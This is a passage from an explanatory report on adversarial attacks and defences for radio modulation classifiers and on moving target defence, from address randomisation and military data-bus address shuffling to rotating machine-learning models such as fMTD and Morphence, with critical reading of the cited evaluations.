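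In a further test, one radio sent the perturbation while a second sent and received the signal through separate antennas, with random delays between the two radios. The attack became only moderately less effective. Flowers and colleagues had not tested this "cover" attack, and Sandler and colleagues suggest that one drone could use it to hide the signals of a whole swarm.

The conditions favoured the attacker, though. A cable synchronised the two radios' clocks, which removed the tuning errors that had weakened the attack in Flowers and colleagues' simulations. The attacker also had full knowledge of the classifier, and the signals from the public dataset were nearly free of noise. In Sandler and colleagues' own simulations, strong enough noise cancelled the universal perturbations completely, whereas PGD perturbations still worked against noise of equal strength. The experiment shows that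 real radio equipment can deliver the attack across a room, but it is much weaker evidence that the attack would work across a battlefield, where distance, movement and other transmitters would add distortion.

### When the transmitter is the one defending itself

The same technique can serve as a defence. Hameed and colleagues consider a transmitter that perturbs its own signal so that an eavesdropper misreads the modulation, while the intended receiver decodes the message as usual and does not need to know about the perturbation. In their simulations, the eavesdropper's network chose among eight modulations after 128 samples. The perturbation had about 7% of the signal's energy, or roughly −11.5 dB. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the eavesdropper's accuracy changed as follows:

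| Modulation | Without perturbation | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| GFSK | 100% | 2% |
| CPFSK | 100% | 96.3% |
| 8PSK | 98.6% | 1.7% |
| BPSK | 100% | 76% |
| QPSK | 99.6% | 7% |
| 4PAM | 100% | 9.6% |
| 16QAM | 48% | 37.6% |
| 64QAM | 52.6% | 37.6% |

Average accuracy fell from 87% to 33%, but the protection varied widely between modulation schemes. QPSK and GFSK signals were almost impossible to identify and had no bit errors at high signal-to-noise ratios. CPFSK remained recognisable because the perturbed signal kept its characteristic shape. 64QAM was hard to identify even without perturbation, and perturbing it caused many more decoding errors.

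Hameed and colleagues reduced those errors by including the bit error rate when they calculated the perturbation. They also tried a stronger error-correcting code, in which half of the transmitted bits carried data instead of two thirds. With both changes, 64QAM had no errors at signal-to-noise ratios of 16 dB and above, but the stronger code reduced the data rate by a quarter.

The transmitter needs a model of the eavesdropper's classifier to compute perturbations, but it is unlikely to have access to the classifier itself. Hameed and colleagues therefore also computed perturbations on a surrogate network with the same design but separate training. These worked about as well as perturbations computed on the eavesdropper's own network at medium signal-to-noise ratios, but much less well at high ratios. An eavesdropper who periodically retrained the same network would therefore gain little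 protection at medium ratios, and more when reception was very clear. This is a warning for moving target defence, although the experiment compared only two networks of one design.

Better training helped the eavesdropper more. The first network had learned from signals at a single noise level. Hameed and colleagues then trained it on 21 noise levels, starting with the cleanest signals and gradually adding noisier ones. This training used about twenty times as much data and no adversarial examples, yet the network identified the modulation more than 60% of the time, even against an idealised attack that edited the received samples directly. A larger perturbation fooled the improved network again but caused many more bit errors, which the transmitter could reduce by sending data more slowly.

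A receiver's filter can also remove much of a perturbation, because receivers routinely discard frequencies outside the signal's band and standard attacks spread their energy across the whole spectrum. Wen and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, used HisarMod2019.1, a public dataset with 26 modulations, to simulate an eavesdropper with such a filter. With perturbations at −20 dB and a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB, four standard attacks changed the classifier's answer on 92% to 98% of signals without the filter, but on 41% to 45% with it.

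Wen and colleagues then designed a perturbation that stays within the signal's own band. It fooled the classifier on 93% of signals without the filter and 90% with it, and did nearly as well against three other types of filter. The original filter had looked useful as a defence only because the standard attacks were not designed with it in mind. The new attack assumes that the transmitter knows the classifier and can guess the filter's width. Assuming it can guess the width is reasonable, since an eavesdropper's filter has to let the signal through. Wen and colleagues left attacks on unknown classifiers and the effect of fading on the perturbation to future work.

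### Defences tested in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training is the usual defence for radio classifiers, as it is for images. All the defence results in this part come from simulation.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, put a second network in front of the classifier to clean up each signal. During training, this denoiser receives mixtures of a clean signal x and random noise ε,

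t · x + (1 − t) · ε

and learns to recover x. A mixture with t = 1 is clean and one with t = 0 is pure noise. In use, the operator sets a value of t that tells the denoiser how corrupted to assume the input is. If the value is too high, much of the perturbation remains. If it is too low, the denoiser removes part of the signal as well. On signals that nobody had attacked, accuracy ranged from 38% at t = 0.7 to 80% at t = 0.9.

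Liu and colleagues chose t = 0.85 for their main comparison. They used RML2018.01A at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. Random guessing among its 24 modulations would score about 4%. The table gives robust accuracy under the weakest and strongest versions of each attack they tried.

| Attack | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | – |
| PGD | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| MIM (iterative attack with momentum) | 34.6% | 22.8% |
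| AutoAttack | 46.7% | 37.8% |
| DeepFool | 62.2% | 60.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| NES (a query attack) | 66.2% | 43.0% |

The adversarially trained classifier, which was trained on ten-step PGD examples, did worse than the denoiser throughout. It scored about 64% on clean signals, 30.2% under the strongest DeepFool attack and 32.1% under the strongest Carlini–Wagner attack. Its training had included neither attack. Even against PGD, the denoiser's robust accuracy was at least a fifth higher. The denoiser also took 1.21 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training, because it learns from clean signals alone.

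There is good reason to distrust this lead, because Liu and colleagues describe no attack aimed at the denoiser and the classifier together, which an attacker who knew of the denoiser would try first. Their results also suggest that the attacks did not account for the denoiser. AutoAttack includes refined forms of PGD and should normally leave accuracy at least as low as PGD does, yet here it left accuracy slightly higher. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which look for the smallest change that alters the answer, did the least damage. That result is what one would expect if the perturbations only just fooled the bare classifier and the denoiser then removed them. Wen and colleagues' experience with filters suggests that such an advantage can disappear quickly. Adversarial training may well have faced the harder test, since its attacker needs to follow the gradient through only one network.

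*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that tries to find and discard the damaged parts of a signal. One network first decides whether the signal has been attacked. It correctly identified about 97% of clean signals and nearly all signals under medium or strong PGD attacks, but it detected Carlini–Wagner attacks less reliably. If it detects an attack, the defence uses Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each contributor (here, each of the signal's 128 positions) adds to a joint result. The defence averages these values over 330 attacked signals with known labels, removes the positions that do the most harm, and retrains the classifier on attacked signals without them.

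With the strongest perturbations tested on RML2016.10a, this defence raised accuracy over the undefended classifier by about 25% under FGSM, 51% under BIM (an iterative form of FGSM) and 34% under PGD. Ordinary adversarial training came close only when the attack was weak and matched the training examples. With 40 labelled signals instead of 330, accuracy under the strongest PGD attack dropped by 8.69%. The evaluation used standard attacks. An adaptive attacker who learned which positions the receiver discards could put the whole perturbation into the others.

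Attackers can poison radio classifiers too. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in a classifier using the distortions that radio hardware adds to a signal. The paper leaves countermeasures to future work.

The most demanding of these tests changed both the attack and the radio environment. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on RML2016.10a and tested them on RML2018.01A, which simulates harsher channels, using the seven modulations the datasets share. They generated adversarial examples on surrogate models, pairing eleven network designs with five attack methods. They used 50 of the 55 combinations for training and the other five for testing, so neither those combinations nor the test environment had appeared in training.

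Without adjustment to the new environment, a classifier trained only on clean signals got 79.6% of the attacked signals wrong, compared with 85.7% for random guessing. Standard adversarial training reduced the error to 66.0%. Owfi and colleagues reduced it to 53.6% with meta-learning, which treats each combination of surrogate and attack as a separate task and looks for parameters that a few more training steps can adapt to a new task. When the classifier also adapted using unlabelled signals from the new environment and ten labelled ones per modulation, the error fell to 39.1%. These errors include the effects of the unfamiliar channel and ordinary noise, so they do not measure the harm done by the attack alone.

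With five labelled signals per modulation, the adaptation took 0.464 seconds, so computing time need not prevent a receiver from updating its model in the field. Getting the labels is a bigger obstacle. Owfi and colleagues take them from pilot signals, which a cooperating transmitter sends in a known form. A receiver listening to an opponent has no cooperating transmitter, so it would need labelled signals from another source to adapt this way.

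## What did moving target defence promise in computer networks, and what did it deliver?

Military radios used a form of moving target defence, called frequency hopping, long before computer networks adopted the idea. The transmitter and receiver use a shared secret key to generate the same seemingly random sequence of channels, and they change channel together, often many times a second. An opponent without the key cannot predict the next channel. If the radios use 100 channels, a jammer that stays on one disturbs about 1% of the transmission, while a jammer that covers all 100 can put only a hundredth of its power on each. A more capable jammer can search for the signal after each hop, but it has to find the signal before the next hop.

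Moving target defence tries to give computer networks the same advantage. It has delivered less than its early supporters hoped, because many networks have few positions to move between and attackers can often get in through a part that does not move.

### How the idea got its name

The US government named moving target defence during the National Cyber Leap Year, a search for new approaches to security that began in October 2008. Researchers and companies sent in 238 responses, which officials condensed into five directions, including moving target defence. NITRD, the federal programme for networking and information technology research, then held a summit in August 2009. The *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 Co-Chairs' Report* (2009) sums up the goal of moving target defence as "attacks only work once if at all".

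The summit's chairs observed that addresses, software and settings stay the same for long periods. Like a fixed model, such a system gives attackers time to study it, and an attack that works on it will probably work on many others. The usual remedies fall short because nobody can write large programs without flaws, owners cannot patch a flaw they have not heard of, and malware changes its appearance faster than defenders can describe it. The chairs proposed that defenders copy malware by continually changing their own systems. They saw that the main difficulty would be keeping such systems dependable for users and maintainable for owners.

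The federal cybersecurity plan of 2011 made moving targets a research thrust, according to SoS Newsletter's *Moving Target Defense*. The plan aimed to raise attackers' costs and limit the exposure of vulnerabilities, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *White House wants feedback on moving target*. These aims were more modest than the 2009 slogan of attacks that work only once.

### Three design choices

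A designer has to decide what moves, when it moves and how to choose the next state. NITRD calls the range of possible states the "space to move", and notes that spare copies alone do not create this space. Ten identical servers share the same flaws, so switching between them achieves nothing. As with models, the copies have to differ in ways that affect whether the attack works.

Moving target defences can change many parts of a system. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, describe defences that move a program's code and data to random places in memory. Others scramble the program's instructions with a secret key and unscramble them just before the processor runs them, so any code an attacker has injected becomes nonsense. Network defences usually change addresses. In electricity grids, operators can change the physical properties of transmission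 lines. An attacker who forges meter readings has to make them agree with the grid's electrical model, and forgeries based on the old model may no longer fit after the change.

Movement can follow a schedule or respond to events. Scheduled movement works even if the defender never detects the attacker, but it may move the system unnecessarily. Datar and Dujardin (2025), in *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence*, modelled movement in response to events as a game in which the attacker probes a system and the defender notices only some of the probes. The defender can restore the system to its original state at any time, but each restoration carries a penalty. The best policy is to keep a running estimate of the probability that the attacker has taken control, and to restore the system once that estimate passes a threshold.

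A moving target defence that always chooses the best next state may be predictable. Many grid defences calculate a single best setting for each operating condition. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, point out that similar conditions then produce similar settings, which an attacker can learn over time. They trained a generative model to propose many different settings of comparable quality, so that operators can vary their choice.

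### What movement adds against guessing

Address space layout randomisation is the most widely used moving target defence. To hijack a program, an attacker often needs the exact memory address of a useful function, so the operating system shifts the program's components by a random amount each time the program starts.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked this defence on a 32-bit Linux computer, where the shift had 65,536 possible values. Their target was a web server to which they had added a common flaw that let an overlong input redirect the program to an address the attacker chose. On each try, they guessed the shift and sent the program to where a harmless pause function would be if the guess was right. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, and the server replaced it with another that had the same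 layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, which revealed the shift and therefore the address of every other function in the same library. The attack took 216 seconds on average.

An obvious improvement is to choose a new layout after every guess. Shacham and colleagues calculated how much this would help. Let N be the number of possible layouts. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess, and the right one is equally likely to be anywhere on the list. The average number of tries is

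(N + 1) / 2 ≈ 32,768

If the layout changes after every try, the attacker has nothing to cross off. Each try succeeds with probability 1/N, so the average is

N = 65,536

Constant movement therefore only doubles the attacker's work, which would add less than four minutes at the speed of the original attack. It also makes success uncertain, because 65,536 tries are bound to find a fixed layout but have only a 63% chance of finding a moving one.

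Enlarging the space helps far more, because each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 bits available for randomisation. At about 150 guesses a second, the rate of their attack, an attacker would need more than a century on average to find even a fixed layout among 2⁴⁰ possibilities.

The factor of two applies to an attacker who learns almost nothing from a failed try. If every probe instead revealed which half of the remaining positions contained the right one, an attacker could find a fixed layout in 16 probes. If the layout changed after each probe, the earlier answers would be useless and the attacker would again need 65,536 guesses on average, about 4,000 times as many. The benefit of movement thus depends on how much the attacker learns from each probe, and an attacker who uses queries to improve an adversarial example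 step by step has more to lose than one who guesses addresses.

Shacham and colleagues made a related exception for layouts that leak in some other way, since frequent changes limit how long the leaked information is useful. Later designers built on this idea. *Adelie* (2022) describes a system that keeps moving Linux drivers while they run, to keep each address valid for as short a time as possible.

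Attackers can also reduce the number of possibilities they have to guess among, or avoid guessing altogether. Evans and colleagues give the example of placing 127 bytes of do-nothing instructions in front of injected code. A jump that lands anywhere in this padding still leads to the injected code, so one guess covers up to 128 positions, which could reduce 65,536 possibilities to 512. An attacker who inserts commands into a website's database queries doesn't need a memory address. Evans and colleagues concluded that the benefits of moving target defences are often much smaller than one would expect, but can be significant when an attack takes a long time to prepare.

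### Moving addresses on aircraft and vehicles

MIL-STD-1553 is a military standard for a data bus, the shared cable over which an aircraft's radar, flight controls and displays exchange messages. Satellites and weapon systems use it too. The standard dates from the 1970s and has no encryption or authentication. A controller directs up to 31 terminals, each with its own address, which normally stays fixed.

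At Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US national security, Jenkins, Vugrin and colleagues developed a way to change device addresses, described in *Moving Target Defense for Space Systems*. The scheme is essentially frequency hopping with addresses in place of channels. The devices receive a secret 128-bit key before operation. The controller then broadcasts a second number, which need not be secret, and every device combines the two to generate the same table of shuffled addresses. After that, the controller only has to broadcast a short index that tells each device where in the table to find its new address. An eavesdropper can read the index but doesn't have the table needed to find the addresses.

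To test it, Jenkins and colleagues had two devices work out a number sequence together over a real bus while an eavesdropper tried to collect the messages to one of them. The eavesdropper listened only to one address, which it picked at random. It captured about 3.2% of the target's messages, compared with all of them when the address was known and fixed. The paper reports this as a 97% reduction in "adversarial knowledge".

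The figure follows from the number of addresses, since 1/31 is 3.2%. Any even shuffle would have produced it, and how often the address changed made no difference. The test also assumed that the eavesdropper would filter messages by address. The bus carries its data unencrypted, so an eavesdropper who recorded everything and recognised the target's messages by their content would probably have kept far more than 3%.

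Jenkins and colleagues also considered a "learning" eavesdropper who notices each change of address and finds the target again after a delay. They assumed the length of the delay instead of training a model to find the target. If the address changes every N frames (a frame is one scheduled round of messages) and the eavesdropper needs L frames to catch up, the share of messages captured is (N − L)/N, or zero if L is at least N. Each change also requires one extra message, and frames in the test had only two messages each. The table applies this formula to four rates of change.

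| Address changes every | Extra messages | Captured if catching up takes 8 frames | Captured if it takes 4 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 frames | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 10 frames | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| 20 frames | 2.5% | 60% | 80% |
| 100 frames | 0.5% | 92% | 96% |

On a busier bus the extra messages would be a smaller share of the traffic, but protecting them would take more time. Anyone with access to the bus could forge the short index message and send devices to the wrong addresses. Jenkins and colleagues suggest adding an authentication code of 16 data words, which would lengthen the message from 40 to about 360 microseconds.

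*New cybersecurity technique keeps hackers guessing* (Army Research Laboratory, 2021) describes DESOLATOR, a US Army system that shuffles the network addresses of the computers inside a vehicle. It uses reinforcement learning to decide how often to shuffle and how to divide the network's capacity. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. DESOLATOR's reward depends on how long an address stays exposed and how many data packets the network drops, so the program cannot improve security by bringing the network to a halt. The Army's announcement gives no measurements of exposure time or packet loss, so it doesn't show how well the design works.

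### Can an attacker learn the pattern?

Sandia later tested its shuffling against an attacker that could learn. It sent logs of bus traffic to Purdue University, where researchers trained a neural network to predict the coming addresses. Sandia National Laboratories' *Hackers could try to take over a military aircraft* gives the results on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than chance. The network scored 0.9 on one shuffling routine, where it could predict the next three addresses, and 0.2 on a more dynamic routine.

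Both routines had the same 31 addresses, so the small address space cannot explain the difference. A sound generator with a secret key should leave no pattern that an attacker could find in practice, so a score of 0.9 suggests that the routine is weak. Ordinary statistical checks may not reveal this weakness. Jenkins and colleagues had used nine measures of unpredictability to test their scheme. Every version averaged at least 0.8 out of 1, but they warned against reading the average as an absolute score.

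The timing of changes can also help an attacker. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) simulated the control network of a civilian water treatment plant, in which seven devices take temporary addresses from a pool of 32. An attacker watched the changes and trained a model to predict the next assignment. The changes came at fixed intervals, so the attacker knew when to look, and each device stayed within its own part of the address range, which also made prediction easier. The model was correct 45.2% of the time, against 3.1% by chance.

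Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues then varied each interval at random by up to 25% in either direction, and let devices stay within their own range in at most every second change. The attacker's success rate fell to 8.3%. This was a large improvement, but the rate was still almost three times what chance would give, so some pattern probably remained.

### The conditions for success

Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014) set out three conditions for an effective moving target defence in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*, a paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. The conditions are coverage, unpredictability and timeliness, and they apply equally when the moving part is a learned model. In the definitions below, D is the part of the system that moves and S the part that stays still.

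Coverage means that the attacker gains nothing useful from the part that stays still:

I(D; S) = 0, and S alone is not enough for an attack

I(D; S), the mutual information between the two parts, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Hobson and colleagues treat coverage as all or nothing, because a single fixed part may be all the attacker needs. Many Linux programs at the time loaded their libraries at random addresses but kept their own main code at a fixed address, which attackers could use instead. The water plant has a similar gap, because its devices keep their real addresses behind the temporary ones. An insider who knows a controller's real address can still send it commands.

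Unpredictability requires a large number of states that the attacker cannot tell apart:

H(D) ≫ 0

H is entropy, measured here in bits. In 2014, Linux gave the positions of libraries 28 bits of entropy, or about 268 million possibilities, but it usually moved all the libraries as one block, so an attacker who learned the address of one knew the rest. The aircraft bus has fewer than 5 bits even if its shuffling is perfect. That may be enough where a wrong guess sets the attacker back or exposes them, but it won't stop anyone who can keep guessing.

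Timeliness means that the system moves between the attacker's last observation and the moment the attack takes effect. If an attack takes time T, then nothing the attacker saw up to time t₀ should help at time t₀ + T:

I(D at t₀ + T; D at τ) = 0 for every τ ≤ t₀

How quickly a defence must change therefore depends on the attack. Xiao and Weng cite earlier work suggesting that hourly changes may be enough in a power grid, because an attacker needs time to learn each new configuration. The water plant's addresses changed every 160 seconds on average, yet an attacker making two probes a second could try all 32 in 16 seconds. Changing addresses at that rate was not enough, so the defence also slowed the attacker by restricting and then blocking any source that repeatedly probed unused addresses.

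This combination cut the share of probes that reached a live device from 99.5% to 14.8%. Random probing of a pool of 32 addresses, seven of them live, would succeed 21.9% of the time. The further drop to 14.8% came from blocking the attacker, not from moving the addresses.

Hobson and colleagues deliberately left out performance and usability, which suggests a further condition, that legitimate users must be able to follow every move. The radio receiver and the bus terminals can do so because they hold the key. The defence itself can do damage when a network moves without regard to its users. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues measured this damage in 50 simulated runs of the water plant by counting how often the water's acidity (pH) left its safe range.

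| Defence | Probes reaching a live device | Packets lost | pH violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | 99.5% | 0% | 0 |
| New addresses every 60 seconds, without checks | 35.2% | 12.3% | 16 |
| Earlier scheme based on reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 5.9% | 5 |
| BALLAST | 14.8% | 0.08% | 0 |

BALLAST uses a learned model of the plant to predict the effect of each change, and postpones any change that might push the plant out of its safe range. It also keeps the old addresses working for about 16 milliseconds after a switch, so that messages already in transit can arrive. These precautions make BALLAST slightly less secure than the earlier scheme, because every postponed change gives the attacker more time.

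Few moving target defences have met all these conditions well enough for everyday use. Hamlet and Lamb (2016), in *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, found that more than a decade of research had produced only a few widely adopted defences, most notably address space layout randomisation. It probably succeeded largely because it requires little of legitimate users. The operating system moves the program and updates the program's own references at the same time, so nobody else needs to know the new locations.

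## How can a learned model be made to move?

People can use a classifier without knowing its parameters, so a defender can replace the model without telling them. This avoids one of the main problems of moving target defence in computer networks, where every legitimate user has to follow each move. However, the defender needs a supply of models that are all accurate but make different mistakes, and training them takes time. Researchers have tried several ways round this since 2008, though their tests often don't make clear how much of the reported benefit comes from movement.

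### The first moving classifiers

The idea reached machine learning through spam and malware detection, where attackers were already using randomness. Rota Bulò, Pelillo and colleagues (2016) give the example of malware writers who hide known exploits behind random strings.

In 2008, Biggio, Fumera and Roli tried randomness as a defence in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*. They used SpamAssassin, a filter that applied 619 rules to each email, added up the scores and blocked the email if the total was too high. They trained 100 sets of weights for the rules, each on 1,000 randomly drawn emails, and the filter selected one set at random. The simulated spammer knew all 100 sets but not which one was in use.

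A small example in the paper shows why this would matter to a spammer. Suppose a message that gets through is worth 5 to the spammer, and the defender is equally likely to use a lenient filter or a strict one. A slight disguise lowers the spammer's return by 3 and beats only the lenient filter, while a heavy disguise lowers it by 6 and beats both. A spammer who knows that the lenient filter is in use can disguise the message slightly and gain 2. A spammer who doesn't know expects to lose 0.5 with the slight disguise (half of 5, minus 3) and 1 with the heavy one, so the best choice is to send the message undisguised, which even the lenient filter catches.

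This deterrent depends on how much the message is worth to the spammer. If it were worth 7, the heavy disguise would gain 1 and the slight one only 0.5 on average, so the spammer would choose the heavy disguise and beat both filters. Uncertainty stops attackers who barely gain from evasion, but only reduces the gain for the others. An opponent trying to get a missile past a target-recognition system would probably still find evasion worthwhile.

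In the experiment, the filters missed 0.97% of unmodified spam on average. They missed 19.55% of disguised spam when the spammer knew the weights in use and 11.21% when the spammer knew only the 100 possible sets of weights. Biggio and colleagues simulated the disguises by lowering the rules' scores directly, without rewriting any emails, which made the spammer's task easier. The filter also chose its weights only once, so the experiment measured the value of keeping them secret and did not test the value of changing them repeatedly.

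Colbaugh and Glass (2013), in *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries*, proposed switching between detectors to stop attackers from working out how a detector makes its decisions. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories, Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, describe the method. The defender randomly divides the features into groups, trains one detector on each group and switches between the detectors. A spammer who discovers which words one detector penalises learns nothing about the others, which ignore those words. However, each detector uses only some of the features, which may make it less accurate.

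The slides also include a theorem that the defender should choose among the detectors uniformly at random when switching, if they are all equally good or if the attacker adapts well. Colbaugh and Glass claimed that their defence outperformed standard fixed methods in two applications.

Models can share weaknesses even when a training method deliberately varies them. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang and Chen (2018) trained a random forest to detect spam. A random forest is a set of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data. Nine of the 57 features appeared in at least 80% of the 100 trees, so an attacker who changed those nine could affect most of the forest. Yang and Chen therefore made the training method less likely to use the features that attackers could best exploit. They also used a random subset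 of the trees to classify each input.

In one example, a spam filter uses three decision trees. A spammer can fool one of them by changing a single feature, the share of dollar signs, but needs two changes to fool a majority. If the filter instead draws two of the three trees and accepts an email only when both accept it, two of the three possible pairs require three changes. This stricter rule would probably block more legitimate email.

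### What changes, and when

Later designs move different parts of the system, and the attacker's uncertainty differs accordingly.

| Mechanism | What the attacker does not know | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one of several models | Which model will answer | With every input |
| Make new models from a base model | The new models' parameters | When the device is idle, or after a set number of queries |
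| Spread small models over a network | Which device's model will answer | With every input |
| Transform the input at random | The transformation | With every input |
| Randomise the output | How the answer will deviate from the model's own | With every answer |
| Choose a defence to suit the input | Nothing, by design | With every input |

The simplest of these is to draw one model at random for each input. MTDeep does this with an ensemble, and sets each model's odds of being chosen by treating the choice as a game against the attacker. *StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) applies a strategic choice of models to malware detection.

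MTDeep uses a small, permanent set of about three to six models and assumes that the attacker knows them all, so the attacker can look for a single perturbation that fools every one. Song, Yan and Tan (2019) make this criticism in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* and propose making new models after the system has left the factory.

### New models for every car

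Car makers tend to install the same vision model in every car. An attacker can buy one car, extract the model and design road-sign stickers that fool all the others. Song and colleagues' fMTD design gives each car its own models.

When the car is idle, for example while it charges overnight, its computer makes copies of the factory model and adds random noise to each copy's parameters. It then retrains the copies on the original training data until their accuracy stops improving. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, retraining a noisy copy took as few as 11 passes through the data, compared with 44 for training a model from scratch. Song and colleagues made 20 road-sign models in about 45 minutes on an embedded computing board. The board weighs 280 grams, which is light enough for many drones.

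All 20 models classify each image, and the majority decides. Disagreement among them can also trigger an alert for the driver to look. The design assumes that the attacker may know the factory model, the training data and the whole procedure, but not the random numbers. New models can replace the oldest ones whenever the computer has time.

Song and colleagues claimed in 2019 that fMTD defeated 98% of attacks on photographs and road signs at the best noise settings. When a person classified the images that raised an alarm, the figure for road signs was close to 100%, but the system also raised an alarm for about one clean sign in 25.

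Running 20 models on every image is slow, so a faster version starts with three and adds others only if those disagree too much. When a bare majority was enough, it used 3.1 models on average and took about 20% of the time the board needed to run all 20 in parallel. When the models had to be unanimous, it used 8.4 on average and took about 50% of that time. Protection fell by only 2.2% at the same rate of false alarms. *DeepMTD* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021), a journal version, tested the approach on two embedded boards.

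The 98% figure depends heavily on the attack. Song and colleagues computed their adversarial examples on the factory model with the Carlini–Wagner method, which changes an input so little that it lands just across the decision boundary. Retraining shifts the boundary slightly, which often puts the example back on the correct side. Only 7% to 17% of these examples fooled a newly trained model, though larger perturbations raised that share on the photographs.

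An attacker who knows the procedure could also make 20 private copies of the factory model and search for a perturbation that fools most of them. The evaluation did not include this attack, although the paper's assumptions allow it.

### One renewal cycle in Morphence

Morphence, which Amich and colleagues developed, also makes new models from a base model, but replaces them after a fixed number of queries. In the version called Morphence-2.0, one cycle has six steps:

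1. The defender copies a trained base model ten times.
2. The defender adds random noise to each copy's parameters. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, so most changes are small and a few are large.
3. Each copy retrains on its own version of the training images, for example with every image rotated or shifted. If a copy doesn't come close enough to the base model's accuracy, the defender goes back to the previous step and adds less noise.
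4. Some of the copies undergo adversarial training. In the main tests these were five of the ten for handwritten digits, and eight or nine for photographs. The remaining copies keep their accuracy on clean images.
5. When an input arrives, a detector measures how far it lies from the training data. The adversarially trained copies handle unusual inputs and the other copies handle ordinary ones. Within the chosen group, the most confident copy gives the answer.
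6. After 1,000 queries, a new set of ten copies, prepared in advance, replaces the old one.

Between replacements, Morphence always gives the same answer to the same input, because the input goes to the same copies and the same copy is the most confident. Resubmitting a failed example therefore doesn't help an attacker, as it could if a model were drawn at random for every input. But for the 1,000 queries between replacements, the attacker faces what is in effect one fixed model. NIST estimates that recent query attacks need fewer than 1,000 queries, which suggests that an attacker who sends most of the traffic could finish before the models change.

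A smaller budget would help, but the defender has to build new sets of models fast enough. Amich and colleagues require that

K × Q × t > T

where K is the number of sets in stock, Q the query budget, t the time per query and T the time needed to build a new set. Their paper gives no figure for T, but Song and colleagues' 45 minutes for 20 models implies about 22 minutes, or 1,350 seconds, for ten. Adversarial training would add to this.

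A camera that sends ten images a second would use up a budget of 1,000 queries in 100 seconds. With 20 sets in stock, the left-hand side is 20 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 2,000 seconds, so the condition holds at first. But the computer uses a set every 100 seconds and takes 1,350 seconds to build one, so the stock would run out after about 36 minutes. Amich and colleagues let the budget vary with the stock, and in this example it would eventually have to rise to about 13,500 queries. A moving model on a small vehicle may therefore have to change sets much less often than one in a data centre.

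### How much of Morphence's benefit comes from movement?

The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Amich and colleagues reported in 2022. SPSA is a query attack that estimates the gradient from the effect of small random changes to the input. In these results, nine of the ten copies in each version of Morphence were adversarially trained, and Morphence-2.0 used the more sensitive of two detector settings.

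| Attack | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model | Original Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 52.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 44.7% |
| SPSA | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 75.1% |

The PGD row is the most informative. The original Morphence, which had the same changing sets of models but no detector, did no better than the ordinary model. It used the prediction of its most confident copy for every input, and for PGD images this was almost always a copy without adversarial training. Adding the detector raised accuracy to 52.0% by sending these images to adversarially trained copies, so the gain came from better sorting rather than movement. The renewal cycle replaces only the models, so the detector stays fixed and an attacker can study it.

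The comparison with adversarial training was probably uneven as well. Against Morphence, the white-box attackers had full access to the base model but not to the copies in use. Carlini–Wagner examples usually transfer poorly between models, so the adversarially trained model's 1.3% accuracy under that attack suggests that the attackers could target it directly. Much of Morphence's lead on Carlini–Wagner may therefore come from the attackers targeting the base model instead of the copies in use.

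Amich and colleagues also tested renewal by itself. They ran SPSA against the first set of copies, then submitted the adversarial examples that worked to the next four sets. About 87% of the examples failed against the later sets on handwritten digits, but only about 21% failed on photographs, where the attacker could reuse nearly four fifths of them without further work.

The 79% that still worked is far higher than the 17% of adversarial photographs that fooled a new model in Song and colleagues' study, probably mostly because the perturbations were larger. Song and colleagues used the smallest perturbations that worked, while Amich and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255. A perturbation that large can push an image far past the boundary, and retraining a noisy copy may not move the boundary far enough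 to put the image back on the correct side.

An attacker who doesn't need to be subtle, as is often the case with radio signals, can easily get round both defences this way.

### Small models spread over a network

Cameras and other small devices often lack the memory for a large model, and small models tend to be easier to fool. Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) addressed both problems in *EI-MTD* by training the models in a data centre and distributing them to the devices.

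The data centre first trains a large network, the teacher, on adversarial examples. It then trains several small networks, the students, by distillation, in which each student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every class. An output of 70% truck, 25% bus and 5% car contains more information than the label "truck" alone, and training on such outputs also passes some of the teacher's robustness to the students.

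Ordinary distillation would produce students that resemble one another too closely. Qian and colleagues therefore trained them together and minimised

average loss of the students + λ × similarity of their gradients

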